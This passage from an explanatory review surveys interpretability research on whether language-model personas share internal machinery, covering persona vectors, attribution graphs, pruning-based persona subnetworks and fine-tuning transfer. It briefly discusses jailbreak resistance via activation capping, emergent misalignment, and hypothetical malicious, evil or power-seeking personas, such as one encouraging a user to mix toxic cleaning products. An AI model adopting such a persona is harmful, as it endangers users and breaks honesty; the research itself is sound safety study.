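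They then used principal component analysis, which finds the direction along which a set of vectors varies most, then the direction at right angles to it that captures the most remaining variation, and so on. Between 4 and 19 of these components accounted for 70% of the variance among the role averages. Beckmann and Butlin give the figures as 4 for Gemma, 8 for Qwen and 19 for Llama.

In all three models, the first component runs from fantastical characters such as bards and ghosts to roles like evaluator and consultant, with the default character close to the consultant end. Lu and colleagues define the Assistant Axis as the average activation of the default Assistant minus the average for the fully played roles. This axis points in nearly the same direction as the first component. Steering away from the Assistant made the models take on other identities more readily, and steering further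 often produced mystical, theatrical prose. When the researchers instead limited how far activations could move from the Assistant's usual range, harmful responses to jailbreaks fell by about half, according to Anthropic.

These results are consistent with a shared mechanism. If one computation is used for every role and depends on a compact description of the speaker, the averages for different roles should differ mainly in that description, and a few dimensions may capture most of it. If 275 unrelated sub-models each wrote to their own directions, the averages would spread over many more dimensions.

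But a compact description does not imply shared machinery, because a few numbers could select among many sub-models. Latitude and longitude, for example, are enough to place 275 cities on a map, though each city has its own streets. The number of components also depends on the 70% threshold and on the list of roles, which the researchers drew up with the help of a language model.

Averaging removes much of the evidence that would show whether personas use separate sub-models. Across 1,200 responses, the steps that lead to any particular answer mostly cancel out, while whatever the responses have in common remains. If the consultant and the ghost used different mechanisms to answer a question about theft, the difference might barely show in their averages. Lu and colleagues found that the persona components explain only 19.4% to 33.6% of the variation in activations during ordinary chat. They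 think the rest probably reflects the content and syntax of the responses, which is where separate mechanisms would mostly operate.

### Features that personas share with the Assistant

In *Many Are My Names*, Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues (2026) compared characters feature by feature in the 34-layer model Gemma-3-4B-IT. In the Assistant setting, the model answered emotional messages as itself. In the Roleplay setting, it answered as a janitor, an English teacher, a factory robot or a dog. In the Story setting, it wrote a story in which a character expressed an emotion.

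The researchers applied sparse autoencoders at three depths to the tokens between turns and to the words "you" and "I". After several rounds of filtering, they counted a feature as present in a setting if its average strength there was at least half its highest average in any setting.

| Features | Layer 9 | Layer 17 | Layer 22 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left after filtering | 108 | 225 | 196 |
| Present in both Assistant and Roleplay | 30 | 44 | 24 |
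| Present in both Roleplay and Story | 7 | 14 | 7 |
| Present in both Assistant and Story | 1 | 7 | 4 |

These counts understate how much the settings share, because one filter removes features that are about equally common in all of them. It calculates the entropy of a feature's activity across six categories (the Assistant, the four personas and Story), scaled so that perfectly even activity scores 1, and discards anything above 0.95. It would discard even a feature that fired in every Assistant and Roleplay sample but only a fifth of the Story samples, which would score about 0.955. It would also remove most features for grammar or common words, which a shared mechanism should use everywhere. The counts therefore describe only the more selective features that remain, and can't be used to estimate how much of the model's machinery is common to all three settings.

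The prompts may explain part of the difference between Roleplay and Story, and part of the overlap between Assistant and Roleplay. Many of the user messages in the Assistant and Roleplay settings were identical except for a line such as "You are a dog named Poppy", whereas the Story prompts asked for a different task. The researchers changed the wording of the instructions and kept only features that survived, which reduces this problem but does not remove it.

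Steering with individual features gives stronger evidence. Some features change a text's tone, for example by making it childlike, and others add a concept, such as dogs or teaching. At all three depths, at least 94% of the tone features and at least 71% of the concept features also had a consistent effect on the Assistant. If only the dog character's sub-model could use the dog's features, those features should have had little effect on the Assistant. The steering was strong, at twice each feature's peak activation, and many random directions also had some consistent effect. But their effects were mostly incoherent, and some features gave other characters Assistant-like traits, which no random direction did.

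Danilov and colleagues conclude that a roleplay persona keeps a core of Assistant features and adds its own. For example, a feature that makes the model validate the user's feelings fired in at least 99.5% of samples for the Assistant and for every persona. They also found two features that behave somewhat like a switch between speaking as a character and describing one from outside. One of these fired in 7.7% of Assistant samples and in over 90% of samples for each persona. Such a switch is consistent with gated modules, but it separates immersed writing from detached writing rather than one persona from another. Llama 3.1 8B showed a similar pattern. At three depths, Assistant and Roleplay shared 45, 27 and 34 features, while Assistant and Story shared 0, 2 and 4.

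Deleting features would be a more direct test than adding them, but in a preliminary check, removing a single feature rarely changed the behaviour it normally went with. The researchers attribute this to redundancy, since other features can carry the same information and the model can recover it from the context at later tokens. Failing to damage a persona by deleting one feature is therefore little evidence about whether the persona has its own internal mechanism.

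### Persona directions over time

A model computes new activations for each token, so researchers can track its position along a persona direction through a text. Beckmann and Butlin did this in Qwen 3 32B with a conversation that gradually leads the model to claim that it is conscious. They held the model close to the Assistant end of the axis, but only while it wrote replies. During the user's turns, its position on the axis was almost the same as without the intervention. They infer that the model uses the axis to represent the user while the user is speaking. If so, the same direction represents both speakers at different times, as one would expect if they share machinery.

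In another test, Beckmann and Butlin edited the information that attention heads read from the model's earlier replies, shifting it by about 15% along the Assistant Axis. Asked ten times who it was, the model called itself a "ghost in the machine" every time without the edit and a language model every time with it. The persona seems to persist at least partly because attention carries it from earlier tokens to later ones, so no character would have to keep running in the background while the user speaks. Beckmann and Butlin describe both results as preliminary.

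As four models reasoned through multiple-choice questions, Herrmann and colleagues measured at every token how far the model's state pointed along each of eight persona vectors, computed for roles such as planner, explorer and verifier. The "interpreter" direction was strongest at the start and the "arbiter", which commits to an answer, at the end. The researchers call the eight resulting curves a polylogue, but say explicitly that this does not imply discrete agents or voices in the model.

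Their own controls support that caution. Measuring one state vector along eight directions always gives eight curves, whatever the directions mean. The curves predicted whether the model's answer would be correct, but not clearly better than curves from random directions did. The eight directions also overlapped so much that they amounted to two to four independent ones, depending on the model. Steering particular paragraphs towards the roles associated with correct answers raised accuracy in three models but lowered it from 53.0% to 38.5% in Phi-4-reasoning.

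### Gating and sharing

Beckmann and Butlin argue that persona vectors act as gateways. A trained model, they say, contains many inferential paths, some of which contradict each other, and its position along a persona vector determines which are active. They point out that training on insecure code could hardly teach a model whom a villain would invite to dinner, so the path to that answer must already have existed. In a footnote, they also hypothesize that personas largely share their circuitry, since reusing circuits saves capacity, and that persona vectors modulate how this circuitry operates.

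These two ideas make different predictions about what happens when part of the model is damaged. Suppose someone asks whether it is safe to mix two cleaning products that give off a toxic gas. If the persona vector selects between complete paths, one path produces the Assistant's warning and another produces the malicious persona's encouragement, so damage to the malicious path would leave the warning intact. If the personas share a path, one set of components retrieves the fact that the mixture is toxic, and a later step uses the persona to determine how that fact affects the answer. Damage to the retrieval step would then impair both personas. The Assistant might fail to warn the user, and the malicious persona's answer could no longer depend on which advice was dangerous.

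Steering along the persona vector would turn the warning into encouragement whether the model has a separate path for each persona or one shared path that takes the persona as input. In both cases, it would fail if applied too late. Emergent misalignment doesn't distinguish between the two either, since fine-tuning could exploit ready-made villainous paths or a shared path with a different input. A model could also combine the two, as gated modules do.

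### Truth and preference in different roles

Two studies that Beckmann and Butlin cite test whether internal representations keep their meaning when the persona changes. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) found a direction in Gemma 3 27B that separates true from false answers to yes-or-no questions. They then gave the model a prewritten conversation in which it talks about chakras and ends up describing itself as a god. For questions on that subject, the direction reversed, so false answers registered as true. For general science questions, the direction kept working, and the model still answered 95% of them correctly. When the conversation was an argument between two AI models about whether they are conscious, the direction switched back and forth depending on which side the model was playing.

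Beckmann and Butlin describe this as a truth direction that depends on the persona, but most of what the model represents as true stays the same, and a role changes only how it represents the claims relevant to that role. This is easy to explain if the roles share general knowledge and each modifies part of it. But separate sub-models could also have learned the same science and encoded it in the same way, and Lampinen and colleagues did not establish how the reversal happens. Their result is a reason for caution when comparing features, because a direction that is active in two roles may not mean the same thing in both.

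Gilg and colleagues offer stronger evidence of sharing. They had Gemma 3 27B, as the default Assistant, choose between pairs of tasks. They gave each task a score based on these choices and fitted a linear direction that predicted the scores from the model's activations. Then they asked the model to play other characters, including an evil one whose preferences had a slight negative correlation with the Assistant's (−0.15). The Assistant's direction still predicted the evil character's preferences, with a correlation of 0.24. Harmful tasks also scored higher than harmless ones on this direction when the model played the evil character, and lower when it was the Assistant.

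The direction also affected choices. When the researchers added it to the tokens of one task and subtracted it from those of the other, the model's chance of choosing the first task averaged about 95% across six characters. Reversing the signs lowered this to about 5%. If each character had a separate sub-model with its own way of representing preferences, a direction learned from the Assistant should have had little effect on the other characters. The simplest explanation is that the characters share at least part of the process that turns a preference into a choice, while the character determines which tasks the model prefers.

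The sharing was incomplete, since each direction worked best for the character it came from, and it may not extend to every kind of persona. Gilg and colleagues also compared the default Assistant in Qwen 3.5 122B, a larger mixture-of-experts model, with a version fine-tuned to be a sadist. Each persona's direction had essentially no predictive value for the other, and steering did not produce a comparable effect. Gilg and colleagues suggest that Gemma may share more because it is smaller and has to compress its preferences into a common space, while larger models may have room to represent personas separately.

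## Evidence from circuit analysis

A model can use the same features for two personas but connect them differently, or use different features that lead into the same later steps. Circuit analysis traces these connections from the prompt to the model's answer, so researchers can look for where information about the speaker enters and see which later steps it affects.

### How attribution graphs work

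MLP layers are hard to trace because a single neuron usually takes part in many unrelated computations. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) therefore trained a cross-layer transcoder to stand in for these layers. A transcoder uses features to imitate what the MLP layers do to an internal state, whereas a sparse autoencoder only describes that state. Each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and contributes to the imitated MLP output at that layer and all later ones.

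Substituting the transcoder for the MLP layers gives a replacement model. In tests on an 18-layer model, the best replacement predicted the same next token as the original for 50% of a varied set of prompts. To study a single prompt, the researchers add back the transcoder's errors and hold the attention patterns at their original values. This corrected version reproduces the original output exactly for that prompt, although it may compute it by different steps.

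An attribution graph maps this corrected version's computation. Its nodes are the prompt's tokens, the active features, the error terms and the likely output tokens. Its edges are direct effects of one node on another. For a source feature s and a target t, the edge is

A(s→t) = a_s × w(s→t)

where a_s is the source feature's strength and w(s→t) is the weight connecting the two. A feature with strength 2 and a connecting weight of 0.5 adds 1 to its target's input, and a negative weight would subtract. The target becomes active if its inputs add up to more than a threshold. Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges, so software prunes the nodes that have little influence on the output. Researchers then group features with similar roles by hand.

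The finished graph is a hypothesis about the original model, and researchers test it by intervening on that model. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) examines how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is". In the graph, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which helped to produce "Austin". When the researchers suppressed the Texas features and activated California features taken from a prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento". If it had merely memorised "Austin" as the answer to that question, this swap should not have produced "Sacramento".

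The graphs gave Lindsey and colleagues satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The original method also can't explain why an attention head reads from one word rather than another, which is sometimes the most important step. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) extended the graphs to cover this.

### A preschool student and the square root of 27

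In a short case study in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025), Isaac Kauvar applied the method to a persona. The prompt began by telling Claude 3.5 Haiku that it was a preschool student and should answer directly. Asked for the square root of 27, the model said it didn't know and suggested playing with blocks. It correctly answered 3√3 when the instructions were absent or described a graduate student instead.

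In the graph, features for "preschool student" led to features for preschool-age children, although the prompt mentioned no age. Those age features led to features for role-playing as a child, which strengthened a path to "I don't know". A feature for problems that "cannot easily be solved" also strengthened that path. This difficulty feature was active for the graduate student too, who answered correctly, so it does not cause a refusal by itself. It was inactive for the square root of 25, which the preschool persona answered. Activating it there made a refusal more likely.

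Kauvar also steered the model with a single persona feature. When asked its age, the model normally answered that it was Claude, an AI made by Anthropic. It answered "I'm 5 years old!" when Kauvar set the feature to three times its strength throughout the prompt.

This looks like the shared conditioned mechanism g(c, ẑ). The persona features represent the estimate of the speaker, the difficulty feature represents how hard the question is, and a later step combines them. If the difficulty feature belonged only to a preschool sub-model, it should have been inactive for the graduate student.

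The two personas may also share the features that lead to "I don't know". In the same model, Lindsey and colleagues found "can't answer" features that are active by default when the Assistant receives a question. When asked which sport Michael Batkin plays, the model didn't recognise the name, so these features stayed active and it apologised. For Michael Jordan, "known answer" features suppressed them. When the researchers activated the "known answer" features in the Batkin prompt, the model named a sport seemingly at random. If the preschool persona uses the same "can't answer" features, it uses part of the Assistant's machinery. To test this, researchers would need to compare the features in the two graphs, then suppress the shared ones under both personas.

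One graph records which connections mattered for one persona on one prompt, so it cannot settle whether the machinery is shared. The graph would look the same if only the preschool persona used the path to "I don't know". The persona feature, like a persona vector, could also switch on a separate preschool module. Nor does the graph show whether the model calculated 3√3 without outputting it or never calculated it. A better test would be to damage the features that the graduate student persona uses for square roots, then ask the preschool persona for the square root of 25. If the two share arithmetic, the preschool persona should now fail as well. Anthropic asks readers to treat the results in these updates like preliminary experiments shared at a lab meeting.

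### One question in three languages

Languages offer a more thoroughly tested precedent. The language of a text affects almost every word, so a model could plausibly have a sub-model for each one. Anthropic asked whether a separate "French Claude" and "Chinese Claude" run in parallel or whether there is a common core. To find out, Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. They then swapped three parts of the computation:

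| Part | Swap | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Operation | "Antonym" features for "synonym" features | A synonym of "small" in the prompt's language |
| Operand | "Small" features for "hot" features | The opposite of "hot" in the prompt's language |
| Language | One language's features for another's | The opposite of "small" in the new language |

The replacement features for "synonym" and "hot" came from English prompts, but they also worked in French and Chinese. The synonym swap is especially informative because it was made in the middle layers, at the last token, after the model had read the whole question. It resembles the result patch in the Persia and Iran example. If each language had its own circuit for antonyms and synonyms, features from an English run should have had little effect on a French one.

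The researchers had to activate the synonym features at six times their normal strength, so the experiment shows more clearly what those features can do than how much they usually do. But the swap started to work at about four times normal strength in all three languages.

For each pair of languages, Lindsey and colleagues also calculated the Jaccard overlap between the features active on a whole paragraph and those active on its translation, using unrelated paragraphs as a baseline. Features in the first and last layers were mostly specific to one language, while many in the middle layers were shared. Claude 3.5 Haiku shared more between languages than a smaller model did. Gilg and colleagues proposed the opposite pattern for personas, in which larger models have room to keep preferences separate.

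The result is closer to gated modules than to one uniform mechanism, and it fits the translation experiments in which researchers patched concepts and languages separately. English also seems to be the default, since the shared features for "large" connect more strongly to English words, while other languages depend more on their own output features. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) shows that the same part of a network can still work in different ways. In a task where the model has to work out who receives something, the circuits for different languages used common components, but the signals passing between them were specific to each language and more similar for related languages.

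An example from arithmetic is closer to the case of different kinds of writer. Lindsey and colleagues found a feature for adding a number that ends in 6 to one that ends in 9. It was active in plain sums, academic citations, a table of astronomical measurements and a table of business costs. One citation gave volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, and the model predicted the year 1995 by adding the volume number to the year before the journal began. When the researchers replaced the feature with one for 9 + 9, the prediction changed to 1998. The model therefore uses some of the same arithmetic machinery to predict very different documents by astronomers, accountants and chemists.

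### Low overlap between eight personas

*Persona Subgraphs* (Murugan, 2025) provides evidence for more separation. It used attribution graphs to compare eight personas in Gemma-2-2B. The Jaccard overlap between their feature sets averaged 21.3% and ranged from 15.9% to 27.1%. Each persona had between 620 and 1,369 "signature" features, mostly in layers 21–24, and amplifying these features reliably changed the model's output.

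A Jaccard overlap of 21.3% understates how much of each set is shared, because the measure divides by all the features in either set. Two sets of 1,000 features with that overlap have 351 in common, about 35% of each.

Whether even that overlap is low depends on what else might reduce it. The most important baseline is the overlap between two prompts for the same persona. If one persona answering two different questions had an overlap of 25%, changing the persona would explain very little of the difference, whereas an overlap of 80% would make the result strong evidence of specialisation. A second baseline is the overlap between two wordings of the same instruction, and a third is the overlap expected by chance.

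Pruning can greatly change such figures. In the multilingual experiment, 20 of the 27 features in the groups labelled as multilingual were active for all three prompts, but only 10 survived pruning in all three graphs. *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (2025) uses the common rule of keeping the features that together account for 80% of the effect on the output. A feature can fall just inside this limit for one persona and just outside it for another. On one of Ameisen and colleagues' prompts, lowering the limit from 95% to 70% reduced the graph from 236 nodes to 27.

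Features can also be too specific. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completed with "during" and found no feature that was active on all of them. Similarly, two personas could have low feature overlap even if they used closely related features for the same job.

A fair comparison would change the persona and keep everything else as similar as possible. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) describes how to generate prompts with the same structure and similar length but different content, which researchers could adapt to personas. They could do this without access to a company's private model, because Hanna, Lewis and Ameisen describe an open library for making attribution graphs that supports Gemma-2-2B.

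The concentration in layers 21–24 is easier to interpret. Gemma-2-2B has 26 layers, and features near the end of a model tend to promote particular words. A pirate and a professor use different words, so their late features should differ even if they share everything before that. Danilov and colleagues found a similar trend among the features they selected in Gemma-3-4B-IT. The Assistant and four roleplay personas each had 53–58% of the selected features at layer 9 but 26–35% at layer 22. All four roleplay personas shared 34 features at layer 9 and 12 at layer 22.

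Murugan suggests that personas are high-level programs built on top of lower-level language processing, which would be a case of gated modules. Researchers could test this by deleting the features characteristic of a pirate persona and measuring how much a professor persona's answers worsen.

### Competition between pathways

Lindsey and colleagues found several pathways at work in almost every prompt they studied. When Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59, one pathway estimates that the sum is near 92 while another computes that it ends in 5, and together they give 95. Suppressing the features for a number ending in 6 changed the answer to 98, which has the right tens digit but the wrong last digit. The pathways are separate enough to be damaged individually, but they divide the work by type of calculation rather than by speaker.

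Other pathways oppose each other. In the Batkin prompt, features for sports push the model to name a sport, while the "can't answer" features push it to apologise. *Competition of Mechanisms* (Ortu, Jin and colleagues, 2024) studied this kind of conflict with 10,000 prompts like "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by". The model could copy "Google" from the prompt or recall "Apple" from training. GPT-2 small favoured the copied answer in 96% of cases.

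Measurements of how much each attention head raised or lowered the logits of the two answers showed that two heads accounted for about 70% of the total effect against the copied answer. Both mainly attended to the word "Google" and lowered its logit, rather than raising the logit of "Apple". Multiplying their attention to that word by five raised the share of cases where the factual answer had the higher logit from 4% to 50%.

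The heads compete only in the sense that they make opposing contributions to one sum, and the larger contribution determines the answer. The two heads that favour "Apple" do so only by making "Google" less likely. Dotsinski, Thakur and colleagues (2025) confirmed this in *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"* when they rephrased the prompts as questions. Strengthening the two heads nearly eliminated copied answers, but more than 1,300 of the 4,329 prompts then produced neither the copied answer nor the correct one.

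Such clear specialisation may not extend to other models. Dotsinski and colleagues reproduced the main results in GPT-2 small and Pythia 6.9B, but in Llama 3.1 8B similar changes to individual heads raised the share of factual answers only from 15% to 22%. In GPT-2, the original intervention worked best on subjects such as cars and electronics, where product names often include the maker's name, as in "Nintendo DS Lite".

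*Tracing the Persona Circuit* (2026) describes competition between personas in similar terms. In its account, a model gathers clues about the character it should play, combines them into a stable intention, and then turns that intention into words. Models often drift back to their usual assistant style in long conversations. The paper reports that this often happens when the requested persona is still present internally but too weak to overcome the default. Strengthening the persona's signal as the model wrote made its character more consistent without retraining.

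A single mechanism with two inputs can produce drift of this kind, without separate Assistant and pirate agents. Suppose a model's voice depends on its position along one direction, where positive numbers mean "pirate" and negative numbers mean "Assistant". Training contributes a constant −3, and the instruction to be a pirate contributes +5 at first, for a total of +2. If the instruction's contribution falls to +2 as the conversation grows, the total falls to −1 and the model returns to the Assistant voice. *Steering at the Source* identifies just three attention heads that govern persona and style. This suggests that control over voice can be compact, though the parts it controls could still be separate.

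To be rival agents in Marks and colleagues' sense, two pathways would each need their own preferences, and looking ahead is not enough. Given a poem's first line, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", Claude 3.5 Haiku activated features for both "rabbit" and "habit" before it began the second line, which it normally ended with "rabbit". When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the "rabbit" feature, the model ended the line with "habit" and changed the earlier words to fit. The two features promote competing endings, but the same rhyme features activate both.

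## Evidence from weights, pruning and fine-tuning

Attribution graphs trace a model's activations on one prompt at a time. But a sub-model by definition has its own parameters, so the most direct place to look for one is the weights. Ye, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Your Language Model Secretly Contains Personality Subnetworks*, make the strongest published claim to have found one. They conclude that a language model already contains a specialised subnetwork for each of many personas, and that deleting the other weights is enough to expose it.

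### Cutting a model down to one persona

Setting weights to zero is known as pruning, and engineers normally do it to make a model cheaper to run. Ye and colleagues prune a model separately for each persona:

1. They run the model on a small sample of text that suits the persona (128 sentences by default) and record the average size of each input to each weight matrix.
2. They score every weight by multiplying its own size by the average size of its input.
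3. In each row of the matrix, which holds all the weights that feed one output, they keep the weights with the highest scores and set the others to zero.

The score is

S_ij = |w_ij| × A_j

where w_ij is the weight from input j to output i, and A_j is the mean absolute value of input j on the persona's text. The list of weights to keep is called a mask. At 60% sparsity, a mask keeps 40% of the weights in each row. The method involves no training, and the surviving weights keep their original values.

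Suppose a row has the weights 0.9, 0.5, 0.4, 0.1 and 0.05, and pruning keeps the two with the highest scores, where each score is the weight times its average input. If the average inputs on an introvert's text are 1, 1, 2, 1 and 3, the scores are 0.9, 0.5, 0.8, 0.1 and 0.15, so the first and third weights stay. If the average inputs on an extravert's text are 1, 2, 1, 1 and 3, the scores are 0.9, 1.0, 0.4, 0.1 and 0.15, so the first and second stay. In both cases, pruning keeps the largest weight and removes the two smallest.

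This scoring rule comes from Wanda, an existing pruning method. Ye and colleagues also use a version based on another method, SparseGPT, which accounts for how much each input varies.

Their main test uses the 16 Myers–Briggs personality types, each of which combines four two-way preferences: introversion or extraversion (I/E), sensing or intuition (S/N), thinking or feeling (T/F), and judging or perceiving (J/P). The researchers acknowledge that this is not a validated psychological test, but it gives them a standard questionnaire for each pruned model. The SparseGPT version produced the intended type 75% of the time at 60% sparsity, which would be 12 of the 16 types. The Wanda version's best result was 68.75%, at 40% sparsity, and it fell to 43.75% at 60% sparsity.

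Pruning also beat prompting in role-play. Llama 2 13B chose the reply that suited a character from the sitcom *Friends* 41.8% of the time with a SparseGPT mask and 18.4% of the time with a prompt. This comparison is unreliable, however, because the prompting scores for Llama 2 13B and Llama 3 8B are identical to two decimal places on all five scripts, so one set is probably a copying error. On a two-choice test of power-seeking, prompting scored 41.0%, worse than guessing. The best pruned version of Llama 2 13B scored 56.5%, and ordinary fine-tuning scored 64.0%.

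### How much the masks differ

At 60% sparsity, the masks for opposed personality types keep almost the same weights. They differ by an average of 1.34% for introverted and extraverted types, 1.08% for feeling and thinking, 0.76% for judging and perceiving, and 0.75% for intuition and sensing. Two random masks that each kept 40% of the weights would differ on 48% of all weights. If opposed personalities had separate sub-models, their masks should keep largely different weights.

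Ye and colleagues don't define their percentage precisely. If it is the share of all weights on which two masks disagree, the introvert and extravert masks have 39.3% of the weights in common, and 40.7% appear in at least one of them. The Jaccard overlap is then 0.97, so the two "subnetworks" are almost identical. One percent of a 13-billion-parameter model is still more than 100 million weights, which could change behaviour a lot, but it looks more like an adjustment to a shared model than two complete sub-models. These percentages also come from the version with the 43.75% success rate, not the one with 75%.

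For power-seeking and wealth-seeking, two personas that Ye and colleagues consider similar, they report a Jaccard overlap of 0.40 with Wanda and 0.24 with SparseGPT. To see whether that is high or low, suppose two masks each keep a random fraction q of the weights. A given weight is in both with probability q², and in at least one with probability 2q − q². The expected overlap in a large network is therefore very close to

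q² / (2q − q²) = q / (2 − q)

| Sparsity | Fraction kept, q | Chance overlap |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.2 | 0.11 |
| 60% | 0.4 | 0.25 |
| 40% | 0.6 | 0.43 |
| 20% | 0.8 | 0.67 |

Ye and colleagues don't report the sparsity at which they measured overlap. If it was 60%, as in much of their work, Wanda's overlap of 0.40 is well above chance (the overlap expected between random masks), and SparseGPT's 0.24 is about at chance. At 40% sparsity, both would be below chance.

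Even the correct row of this table would be too low a baseline for Wanda. Both masks start from the same weights, and large weights tend to survive whatever the text is about, so masks made from unrelated texts should also overlap by more than chance. That makes it odd that the masks for two similar personas overlap by 0.40 when those for opposed personality types seem to overlap by 0.97. The two figures may measure different things. A better baseline would be the overlap between two masks made from different samples of the same persona's text.

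Ye and colleagues also have a contrastive version of the method for opposed personas, such as power-seeking and power-rejecting. It first chooses weights for one persona, then excludes them from the other's mask. Because the masks are disjoint by construction, their lack of overlap is not evidence about how the model was organised beforehand. This version did improve the scores, for instance raising the wealth-seeking score of Llama 2 13B from 54.5% to 66.0% with Wanda.

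### What a successful mask can show

If a pruning mask makes a model answer like an introvert, the remaining weights can produce introverted answers on their own, but the full network may not rely on those weights when it gives such answers. Suppose a single mechanism adds up influences towards and against extraversion. Deleting enough of the influences towards it would make the model answer like an introvert, even though the model never contained an introvert sub-model.

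Ye and colleagues offer a layer-restoration test as causal evidence. Llama 3 8B normally answers a personality questionnaire as an ENFJ, but it answers as an INFP when a mask deletes certain weights. They restored the deleted weights in one matrix at a time and repeated the questionnaire. Restoring one attention matrix in the first layer changed the scores little. Restoring an MLP matrix in layer 3 moved the perceiving–judging score from 15–4 to 6–13 and the introversion–extraversion score from 12–2 to 9–5.

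The researchers infer that this matrix helps to encode the INFP persona. But they restored the weights that the mask had removed, so the test shows that the INFP answers depended on the absence of those weights. To test the weights that the mask kept, researchers could delete the ones distinctive of the INFP mask from the full model, then prompt it to play all 16 types. If only the INFP answers got worse, that would be evidence of a separate part.

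The study also lacks two simpler controls, a random mask of the same sparsity and a mask made from neutral text. Either would show how far a model's questionnaire answers drift when it loses 60% of its weights for reasons unrelated to personality. Drift can't explain all of the changes, since the same shift under every mask would not turn one model into a dozen different types. But it could account for part of each change, and it would make some types much easier to reach than others.

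Pruning barely reduced general ability. Llama 3 8B scored 37.8% on the MMLU knowledge test before pruning and 36.9% or 36.2% afterwards, depending on the method. Each personality mask therefore kept most of what the model needs for general knowledge. Since the masks seem to differ little, they probably all share most of it.

### Splitting the weights into parts

Instead of asking which weights are enough to produce a behaviour, parameter decomposition asks which parts of the weights a model uses on each input. Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, set three requirements for these parts. They must add up to the original weights, each input must need as few of them as possible, and each part must be as simple as possible. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) made the method easier to scale by writing each weight matrix as a sum of very simple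 pieces,

W ≈ Σ U_c V_cᵀ

Piece c measures how far the input points along V_c and adds that amount of U_c to the output. Because the pieces are added together and are not blocks of neurons, the method can in principle separate small networks that share the same neurons.

Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, extended this to a whole language model, though a small one with four layers and 67 million parameters. They also made the test much stricter. Deleting any combination of pieces that an input doesn't need, wholly or partly, should leave the output unchanged, so an adversarial search looks for the combination that does the most damage. The decomposition has about 10,000 active pieces, of which the model needs an average of 205 at each token.

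One of their examples shows that a successful mask can be misleading. After "The princess lost", the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. A set of six pieces raises this to 0.895 when everything else is off. The set looks like a subnetwork for "her", and it also works for "The lady lost". But when the adversarial search set how much of the other pieces to leave on, the probability dropped below 0.0005. The six pieces can promote "her", but they can't suppress the pathways that predict other words. When the search included the adversary, the set grew to 150 pieces, and even that didn't capture the whole computation.

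A persona mask could exaggerate a personality in the same way, by removing whatever normally restrains it. Bushnaq and colleagues suspect this problem affects much of the research that finds subnetworks by masking.

The researchers then changed "princess" to "prince". The model needed 160 pieces to predict "his", including 95 of the 150 from the first prompt, at the same positions. The shared pieces include a pathway that detects the verb "lost" and predicts a pronoun, but the pieces that carry forward the information that "princess" is female were absent. This is what one would expect if the model used the same mechanism on a different input.

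The Jaccard overlap between these two sets is only 0.44, even though the prompts are so similar. Vigouroux and Sharkey (2026), in *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks*, found something similar with two lines of Python that import the libraries numpy and pandas. Of the 69 pieces they could match between decompositions, 32 served both lines, 18 only the first and 19 only the second. An overlap of 0.4 between two personas would therefore not be evidence of separate sub-models, because changing one word can produce a similar overlap.

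Vigouroux and Sharkey also decomposed the part of the four-layer model that handles CSS, the code that sets the appearance of web pages. They found 1,638 pieces. A model built from these alone predicted CSS fairly well but failed on every other language they tried. The pieces were not a separate CSS sub-model, because many were also active on other text, and deleting them all would have damaged much else. A smaller group was active almost only on CSS, including one piece that responded to indentation in CSS but not in Python. Deleting such pieces individually made the model worse at CSS without affecting its other languages.

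The model thus handles CSS with some parts specific to it and others that are shared, as in gated modules. However, CSS is a case where specialised parts are more likely, like Finnish and Python in the earlier example.

None of these studies decomposed personas, but the same experiment would work. A researcher could have a model answer the same question as a child and as a professor, compare the pieces it needs for each answer, and delete some of them to check the result. With separate sub-models, the two answers would use mostly different pieces, while with a shared conditioned mechanism they would differ mainly in the pieces that carry the estimate of the speaker. Gated modules would give a result like the one for CSS, with many shared pieces and some that matter to only one speaker.

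The method has weaknesses that matter here. When Bushnaq and colleagues let the adversarial search run for 160 steps instead of 20, it found deletions that ruined the model's predictions, so some pieces judged unneeded were still contributing to them. Vigouroux and Sharkey warn that networks sometimes have several mechanisms for one task, and a decomposition may find only some of them. In the online discussion of *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, one of the researchers says that the method would struggle to separate many circuits in one layer if the model used all of them on every token. This would apply to a set of internal characters that all ran all the time.

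### Teaching one persona and testing another

Fine-tuning can test for separate sub-models without inspecting the model's internals. Developers could train a model on a new fact while it plays a pirate, then ask about the fact while it plays a professor. If the pirate role has its own weights, the training should mostly change those, and the model shouldn't be able to give the fact as the professor. If the two roles share weights, it probably can.

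Transfer is stronger evidence against strict separation than a lack of transfer is for it, because a shared mechanism g(c, ẑ) can also learn to behave differently depending on the estimated speaker ẑ. Habits should be especially easy to tie to one speaker in this way.

*Do capabilities generalize across propensities*, a LessWrong post, comes close to this test, using answer styles instead of characters. The researchers taught models answers to 1,429 questions about events in 2024. They also taught a lookup task with a hidden rule, in which the model had to find two numbers in a table, subtract one from the other and use the result to find a colour. A model learned one task in one style, such as hedging, and the other in the opposite style, such as confidence. The researchers then swapped the styles. In gpt-oss-120b, new facts and the lookup skill carried over almost completely between hedging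 and confident answers, and between bold and plain text.

Transfer was poorer for chess puzzles, the hardest task, and when a model had learned facts with step-by-step reasoning but then had to answer without it. The second failure needn't involve separate parts, since the model may have come to rely on the extra tokens. The models also increasingly ignored instructions to use the other style, particularly when the styles were bold and plain text, where the researchers doubt that the model ever split into different personas. So the post shows that a model can use knowledge learned in one tone when answering in another, but a change of tone is much smaller than a change from pirate to professor.

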